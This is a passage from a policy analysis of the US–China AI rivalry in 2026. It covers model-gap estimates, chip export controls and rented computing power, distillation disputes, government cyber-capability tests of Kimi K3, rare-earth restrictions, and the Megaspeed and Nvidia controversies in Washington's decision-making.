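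China's models therefore give it something worth withholding in one part of the market, large open-weight models, and only for future releases.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. China therefore owns at most about 6% of the world's total, and less once other countries' computing power is counted. Chinese companies can also use chips they rent abroad.

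The gap in production is wider still. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which looks somewhat high. Epoch's estimates imply that Chinese factories will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and that Nvidia alone will make at least 20 times as much. Google, Amazon and AMD add to the American total, but probably not enough to reach 50 times China's.

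China has more computing power than its own factories could have supplied because much of it comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to provide about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027.

The shortage also shows in the laboratories' budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

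Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that none of China's other resources makes up for its shortage of chips, though people who expect it to catch up often cite them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips but doesn't give it more of them. It trains many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies are said to have abundant raw data, but such data matters less than it did because laboratories now do much more of their training on specialised material, some of which Chinese companies have to buy.

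### Why estimates of the model gap disagree

Published estimates of China's lag in AI models range from almost nothing to nine months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) cited the report's figure that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar finding from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark.

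Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On LiveBench in September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. On Artificial Analysis's new index a month later, it scored 32, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The new version puts 60% of its weight on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on, and gives more weight to long practical tasks. ITHome reports that the change widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. Scores on public tests probably overstate Chinese models' abilities. Percentages add to this, because two models near the top of an easy test will look almost equal even if they perform very differently on hard work.

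Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but they depend on how the researcher counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders reached the follower's present score. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present score, and nobody can measure it yet. Almost all published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

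Even a backward-looking gap can be measured in two ways, with different results. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch index when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But the best American model that week, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 7.8 points ahead. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so that lead equals nearly seven months of progress. The two results differ because companies release models every few months and scores move in jumps.

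SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then its rivals work out how it was done and catch up. An estimate of the gap between the two countries will therefore look worse for China just after an American release than just before one.

Researchers also compare different groups of models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models goes back to 2023 and finds a longer average lag. The American standards institute NIST assessed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, according to Inc. Russia. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking ability, but Tom's Hardware later repeated its figure as if it described general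 intelligence.

Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability most closely because it worries them most. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked it to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks.

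The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can probably break into small, poorly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and K3's overall score depends on a single benchmark. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the measured one for a criminal with an ordinary account, who would run into the American safeguards.

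Earlier tests by the British institute found a smaller gap between Chinese and American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it, and on simulated networks it matched one released seven months before it. Both Claude models came out before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump in hacking ability. K3's results suggest that Chinese laboratories had not matched that jump by July.

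| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Business Today, from Stanford | Top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Mint, from Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores, September 2026 | 3% |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models on hacking, to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
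| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Inc. Russia, from NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The most defensible estimate of the American lead for 2026 as a whole is six or seven months. The percentages come from tests on which leading models already score close to the maximum, and the nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of restrictions that are only weeks old. All these estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so their real lead is probably somewhat longer.

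### Rented chips

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that with so little computing power, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, but the gap is about half that. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China gave its explanation in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. It found that China legally buys large numbers of advanced chips, smuggles others, and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment. It also accused Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models through "industrial-scale fraud". John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said China was "dependent on our tech stack" (Quaggin 2026).

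On the hardware side, renting chips has probably helped most. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the trained model. At the usual eight chips per server, that is some 2,400 chips, about three times the level at which the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence.

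That rule now limits this route. The first sign of an effect on model releases is a Tom's Hardware report, based on unnamed sources, of delays at Z.ai.

### The dispute over distillation

A laboratory that distils a stronger model sends it millions of questions, records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce both. The laboratory gets much of the benefit of the other company's research with a fraction of the computing power. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

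American accusations of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, grew through the year. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would set up a process for penalising offenders (House Select Committee on China (2026)). In July, after the launch of Kimi K3, the White House accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of an Anthropic model. On 8 September three American security agencies published an advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described their distillation as "industrial-scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

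In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of service. The American complaint is therefore mainly about broken contracts and the disguised accounts that companies use to get round the restrictions. The word "fraud" in the House report fits the disguised accounts better than the technique.

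Both governments have reasons to misjudge how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips force it to "compete through illegitimate means". That explanation suits people who want tougher rules. It also suits Anthropic, which loses customers to Chinese laboratories and argues that they have stayed close through loopholes in the chip controls and "large-scale distillation attacks".

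The think tank Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap, which helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. This fits the other figures if a fourfold difference in computing power amounts to a lag of six and a half months. A sixteenfold shortage would then put Chinese companies 13 months behind, and distillation would cut that to six and a half.

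Half is better read as an upper limit on the effect of distillation. Subtracting the real lag from the expected one also attributes to distillation the effects of DeepSeek's efficient training methods, everything American laboratories publish, and tests that overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

Kimi K3's poor hacking scores may be evidence that distillation matters. In July, K3 ranked third on general ability but far behind on exploits, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, so a laboratory that trains on those models' answers would see few good examples of attacks. There are other possible explanations, such as Moonshot putting less into that kind of training, and results from one model are not enough to tell which is right.

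American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and several companies now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Washington tightened the rules on rented chips within weeks of these changes. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to separate the effects of the chip rules from those of the companies' defences, though the accusers will say that the wider gap proves their case.

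tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese abilities into those that China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and those that it derives from the United States. The distinction matters for what Beijing can restrict. A laboratory can use distillation to stay close to the leader, but copying will not put it in front. As long as much of the progress is borrowed, Chinese companies will rarely have a model that foreigners cannot match elsewhere.

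### Minerals, where China leads

China has restricted exports forcefully in industries where it is ahead. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the rare earths used in magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and hard drives. A carmaker that cannot get these magnets from China has almost no other suppliers, and a new refinery takes years to build.

China has restricted mineral exports in steps. In August 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its own chip controls. In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. In July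 the United States lifted restrictions it had recently placed on chip-design software for China.

In October 2025, China announced wider rules that would have covered some products made abroad with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value. Beijing suspended them after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and Washington suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of the companies on it. So China has already used its export controls to win concessions on American ones.

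These episodes show that China can run a restrictive export regime. The Commerce Ministry has the laws, the licensing staff and several years of practice. The episodes also support the argument about substitutes, because Beijing has been toughest where buyers have the fewest alternatives. The 2025 limits on battery technology and the solar entries in the October 2026 draft fit this pattern.

Minerals are also easier to restrict than models. Factories use up magnets and keep needing more, so a new restriction hurts them quickly, but a company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it. Exporters have to declare metal at customs, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them across a border undetected.

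Even a dominant supplier weakens its position when it restricts exports, because the countries it cuts off invest in alternatives. In July 2025, after China restricted rare-earth exports, the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. American chip controls likewise led to more orders for Huawei.

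### What it would cost China to withhold its models

Losing access to new Chinese models would affect foreign companies. Coinbase's chief executive said the cryptocurrency exchange had halved its AI costs by switching to Kimi and GLM, and several governments have paid for national models based on Chinese ones. AISI found that on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Some of these users would pay more for an American model. Those with the smallest budgets would keep running the last Chinese version they had, which would slowly fall behind newer models.

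Beijing would gain little bargaining power from such a restriction, because most of the affected users are in countries it wants to befriend. The American government could tolerate Coinbase paying more.

Restrictions would hurt Chinese laboratories sooner than American ones. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If China banned them from publishing weights, they would lose foreign customers and the use of foreign cloud companies' chips. A ban on selling access would be worse, since customers could switch to another supplier within days.

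Chinese laboratories also depend on foreign chips, which used to give Beijing another reason to be careful, because a dispute over models might have prompted Washington to cut off their rented computing power. Since November Washington has begun doing that anyway, so Beijing now risks less by retaliating than it did a year ago. The laboratories still have contracts to lose, though, and some may get licences to continue renting.

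Chan's testimony suggests another reason for patience. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. For that purpose, a model six months behind the best is usually good enough, and a large community of developers who improve open models for free is more useful than secrecy.

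### What the October draft shows

Most of the October 2026 draft avoids these drawbacks because it leaves API access uncontrolled and promises automatic licences for open release. These terms suggest that the ministry did not set out to use AI models as it uses rare earths.

China's strictest restrictions serve purposes for which being behind hardly matters. An AI tool that writes malicious code is dangerous to Chinese networks even if a better American one exists, particularly if the American company screens its users and the Chinese file is free to download. To prevent another sale like that of Manus, Beijing has to control companies and contracts inside China, and it can do that even if their technology is behind. A country's technological position helps explain when it can hurt others by withholding something, but it matters much less when a government wants to keep its engineers at home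 or protect its secrets from hackers.

A country that is behind overall may also lead in some narrow skill. Chinese laboratories are short of memory chips, so they have had to learn to use less memory. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation to store what it has already read. The draft covers methods of making training and use more efficient, so the ministry seems to think they are worth guarding. But DeepSeek usually publishes its methods, and American companies with plenty of chips need them less.

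The licence requirement for the most capable models fits the argument least well. It currently covers products that most foreigners could replace, and the promise of automatic approval reflects this. The requirement makes more sense as preparation for a time when Chinese models are harder to replace.

Early signs suggest that the draft has not stopped anyone. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the ministry published the draft, and promised to release the weights. Inc. Russia reported at the time that it was unclear whether the interim registration rule would apply to the weights. By 27 November Tom's Hardware was ranking K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model. The full catalogue, which will be a harder test, is not yet in force.

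China can impose restrictions, contrary to the claim that it cannot, but it would mostly not benefit from them. It can put heavy pressure on other countries by withholding minerals and some industrial technologies, and it can keep companies, staff and hacking tools at home with moderate harm to itself. Withholding its general-purpose models would, for now, hurt its own laboratories more than the United States.

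American policy could change that balance even if Chinese models did not improve. The bank in Jakarta can ignore a Chinese ban as long as it can buy Fable 5.2. In June, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. If it did so again and extended the order to every American company, Kimi K3.1 Pro might become the best model the bank could get. A Chinese ban would then leave the bank with a worse model from Europe or another country.

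## Who decides, and why neither government has settled

In Washington, the president and a few officials would decide whether to cut off a foreign company, such as a bank in Jakarta, from all American models. The officials disagree about China, and the president keeps reopening questions they thought he had answered. In Beijing, several ministries share such decisions, and outsiders see very little of their debates.

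### The pen and the president

The Commerce Department gets most of its power from its export bureau, BIS, which writes the rules, grants the licences, sends the is-informed letters and publishes the Entity List. Other departments can press for a restriction, but it normally has no legal force until BIS issues it. "Commerce has the pen," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC on 13 November 2026. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) called the interview an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

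Commerce can formally be outvoted on which companies go on the Entity List. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by Treasury where appropriate, can add a company by majority vote. Bessent said four agencies wanted to list Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, but only two of them, State and Defense, always have a seat on the committee, and he did not say where Energy stood. Commerce also leads the committee, so it can slow a case before anyone votes.

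The president can overrule all of them. His former press secretary Karoline Leavitt called him "the final decision-maker on all topics" in The Daily Beast's *Leavitt Reveals What She's Seen in Closed-Door MAGA Clashes*. But officials still have to turn his decisions into rules, and one who dislikes a decision can use that time to ask him to reconsider.

Some of the delay came from a staff shortage at BIS. The bureau lost a group of senior staff in early 2025, including its leading export-control expert, which slowed work on restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule remained unresolved even longer. In July 2025 officials were still debating whether to replace it, according to two industry sources cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era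 AI rule* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, WilmerHale notes.

### Megaspeed, from the first inquiry to the blacklist

Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal case.

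The two sides dispute why it did. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and a person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

Blacklisting was a separate question, and officials outside Commerce had been pressing for it since the autumn of 2025. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) write that a classified memo about Megaspeed reached the president and several cabinet members in May 2026. They report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion that month, again in August, and a third time on 5 November. After the memo circulated, according to the report, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete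 Hegseth and the director of national intelligence pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler to act. One source said the two refused.

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the Situation Room. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Lutnick agreed to look into it, then said he needed to check with the president. Somebody proposed asking him that day, so they went to the Oval Office at about five o'clock. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent's group. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war, and the others answered that China was already doing the things he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop options, and his colleagues told him the president had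 already decided. When Axios published the story six days later, the Commerce Department had still not acted.

The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied the Situation Room exchange reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation," she said. She did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Several of the sources plainly sided with Bessent, so the reported dialogue calls for some caution. The months of delay are better established, because Bessent described them on camera.

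Treasury and the National Security Council then got around Commerce's control over drafting. BIS said in its announcement that they wrote the November rule on remote access to chips themselves. McGuire said the wording suggested that someone had "dragged" Commerce "kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, Washington Post, reprinted by Jewish World Review).

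Hours after the rule appeared, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides". He described one view as "you don't want to insult China" and the other as going "down and dirty". He said he would make a decision, although his government had just published one.

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, 18 days after Trump's third approval and about six months after his first. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. In the official text, Commerce cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

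Lutnick may have read the president better than his colleagues did. One official complained to Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind about the limits. If so, the delay was partly due to Trump's willingness to listen each time. The wavering also makes "hawk" and "dove" poor labels for the two secretaries. In October 2025 Lutnick joined Rubio and Greer in opposing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and Trump dropped the idea, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*. A few days later, Bessent suggested that China might buy Blackwells once newer chips had overtaken them, perhaps in 12 to 24 months (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*). Lutnick and Bessent were also rivals for the Treasury job in 2024.

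### What the Nvidia scandal changed

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation. The two Huangs are not related. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Jensen Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

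The push for tighter controls began long before the scandal, but the scandal made delay embarrassing. Within four weeks of the Times report, the administration had issued a rule and a blacklisting that some of its members had sought for months. The timing strongly suggests that the scandal prompted these actions. On 23 November the government blacklisted Megaspeed, and on the same day Nvidia, at the president's urging, reinstated the executive whose dealings with Megaspeed caused the uproar.

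Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after more than 11 hours of closed questioning in the House. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given Alice Huang confidential information. Under questioning, he said that Nvidia's general counsel had told him in 2025 about the ban on sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia had imposed the ban after some Megaspeed employees resisted an inspection of their systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Senators from both parties doubted his account.

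Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. That concession helps advocates of government tracking, because Nvidia used to say it knew where its chips were.

The committee also wants to hear from Lutnick, and authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," said Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know why the government had let Huang sell to China.

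### Lobbying and the president's reversals

Huang had been lobbying President Trump since early 2025. That April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. Chip industry insiders had expected restrictions on the H20 within days, but KIOS reported that the White House put them on hold after the dinner, and that Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. BIS restricted the chip the same month anyway, and the administration reversed the decision in July, after Huang lobbied in person.

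Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025 followed the same pattern. Lutnick said Huang and Trump had discussed it "more than a dozen times", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. On a podcast, Lutnick boasted of having helped Huang get a direct line to the president. Huang made the same argument about dependence that Lutnick had made in public. Nvidia's access to Trump is therefore on record, and it is reasonable to infer that this access influenced him. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, drew that conclusion about the H20 in 2025, saying that "some CEOs talked the president into it".

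Despite his access, Huang failed to win approval for Blackwell sales when nearly every senior adviser opposed them. His lobbying seems to have worked best when the cabinet was divided or Trump had his own reasons to say yes.

In Congress, Nvidia could get its way by keeping a measure out of a bill. The Senate put the GAIN AI Act, which favoured American chip buyers over Chinese ones, in its version of the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia publicly opposed the act, and congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200. A year later Huang told the Banking Committee that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first", a principle close to that of the act Nvidia had opposed.

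House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry is still open and has not established that they did. The fear of a trade war that his colleagues describe would also explain his conduct.

Trump's own remarks changed within days in November. On 20 November, five days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, he said he wanted China to have only "older chips", that he would accept selling it none, and that the Chinese would then make their own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant that literally, such a ban would undercut his programme for exporting American AI and the new rule's preference for American-owned data centres in countries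 such as Malaysia.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will control the committees and be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's management.

The election also changed the outgoing Congress's incentives. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably replace him, both supported adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. A revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, circulated in November, would make permanent the ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Brendan Steinhauser, the advocate who gave Marketplace his odds on the measures, expects a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers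 gain more control over chips.

The election result may push Trump the other way. Han Shen Lin of the consultancy Asia Group told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the defeat "tempers Trump's negotiating leverage". Having lost Congress, Trump may value a success abroad more highly, and he can reach an agreement with Xi Jinping without Democratic votes. So the election has probably strengthened support for controls in Congress and for restraint in the White House.

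### Who has a say in Beijing

In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) comes closest to being the main decision-maker, but only on exports. Other bodies decide which chips may enter the country, which foreigners may buy a Chinese company and which chatbots the public may use.

| Body | What it controls | Recent action |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the party leadership | The general line, and disputes between ministries | Xi's July speech, which called for both open source and "secure and controllable" AI |
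| MOFCOM | Export licences and trade retaliation | Draft controls on AI in October; threat of countermeasures in November |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | The technology export catalogue, with MOFCOM | Joint revisions of the catalogue |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Industrial planning and the review of foreign purchases | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus; limits on Nvidia imports |
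| Industry ministry | The chip and telecoms industries | Limits on Nvidia imports |
| Internet regulator | Registration of public AI services; data rules | Registration of more than 800 language models |
| AI companies | No formal power | Attendance at MOFCOM's meetings on export limits |

These bodies want different things. The planners protect Huawei's market, which leaves the laboratories short of chips. MOFCOM has to guard technology without giving Washington a pretext to retaliate. The companies need foreign customers. Outsiders cannot tell how strongly each ministry argues for its position, or what happens when two of them disagree.

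The best outside account is brief and names no ministries or people. Chan told the Washington Post that one part of Beijing, which he thought was the more influential, wants to build up the domestic chip industry and end the country's reliance on Nvidia. He contrasted this with the leadership's wish to keep pace with American AI companies.

Some disagreement is visible in the resulting policies. Officials restricted the H200 and then relaxed the limits when computing power ran short, which suggests that the laboratories, or a ministry sympathetic to them, can sometimes win an exception. The October draft left out the harshest ideas from the summer's meetings on exports. Someone may have argued successfully against them, or MOFCOM may have left them for a different law.

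The public knows about the American quarrel because cabinet members discuss it on television, officials leak and Congress publishes licensing records. No Chinese minister has blamed another for a delay on television. Reporting on Beijing relies on a few unnamed people and on company executives who must stay on good terms with their regulators, so a month without news could mean agreement, deadlock or routine drafting.

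Three weeks after the comment period on MOFCOM's October draft closed, the ministry had not published a final text. MOFCOM published the draft of its previous revision in January 2025 and the final version in July, so a wait of a few weeks is normal and does not by itself show that Beijing is holding the text back for the trade talks.

### The trade truce

The truce that Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea in October 2025 has done more than anything else on record to hold back American controls. In November 2025, BIS suspended for one year its rule extending the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). It then made no additions to the Entity List until it listed Megaspeed. By 11 November 2026, that gap was already the longest in more than a decade, according to Reuters'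 *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

The restraint began before the truce. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had told BIS to avoid tougher controls on China because it wanted to protect trade talks and secure a meeting with Xi. Twenty security experts and former officials prepared a letter of protest (report summarised in Singh 2025, *Tech curbs?*).

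China's hold on minerals explains much of this. A senior official told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was once warned that every US car plant would shut within two or three months without more Chinese magnets. Shipments still arrive more slowly than Washington wants. Trump's motive is unusually well documented because he has also said in public that acting against chip diversion could cause "a blow-up with China".

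There is less evidence of Beijing's motives. Its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended until late November, and MOFCOM threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing should hold off on rare earths and negotiate with "the friendly pockets" of Trump's team. She thinks Chinese officials know that divisions in Washington are driving the new controls. If she is right, Beijing has a reason to postpone its own restrictions, because a harsh Chinese rule would strengthen Bessent's side of the American quarrel.

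The truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027, about a week after the new Congress takes office. Until then, both governments have a reason to avoid wrecking it. The deadline also gives each of them a reason to have a threat ready, and MOFCOM's draft could serve as one, whatever the ministry intended.

### Summits and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump has approved action on chip diversion three times, each time in the same month as one of these meetings or the month before. The timing may be a coincidence, and the reporting does not attribute the delays to the summits. But on his way to Shenzhen Trump said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." With a summit every two or three months, that concern would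 nearly always apply.

The meetings have also opened talks on AI itself, led by Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Before Shenzhen, the two agreed in principle in New York to coordinate. Their November agenda covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, which reported that the talks had so far produced few tangible results.

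On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

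These talks could ease the choice between security and openness, at least for the most dangerous models. If both governments tested for the same hacking or biological-weapons abilities, each could restrict such models without the other treating it as an attack. So far the talks have mostly added a reason to wait. American officials insist that export controls are not negotiable, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expects the Chinese to raise them every time, since they are the main obstacle to China's progress. Bessent runs the safety talks and is the cabinet's strongest advocate of chip controls. Remler reads this as a signal that cooperation on risk will not get China access to chips.

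Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year but would not change Washington's choice to compete. The blacklisting of Megaspeed four days later fits his view.

### Commercial interests, security scares and beliefs about AI

Commercial interests influence both governments, but they conflict within each country. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wants Washington to stop it. In China, Huawei gains from limits on American chips, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered millions of Nvidia cards. The American lobbying is visible in dinners, podcasts and testimony, but the record for China shows only that companies attended meetings. The laboratories probably influenced the October draft's promise of automatic licences for open release, because it suits them so well, but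 that is a guess.

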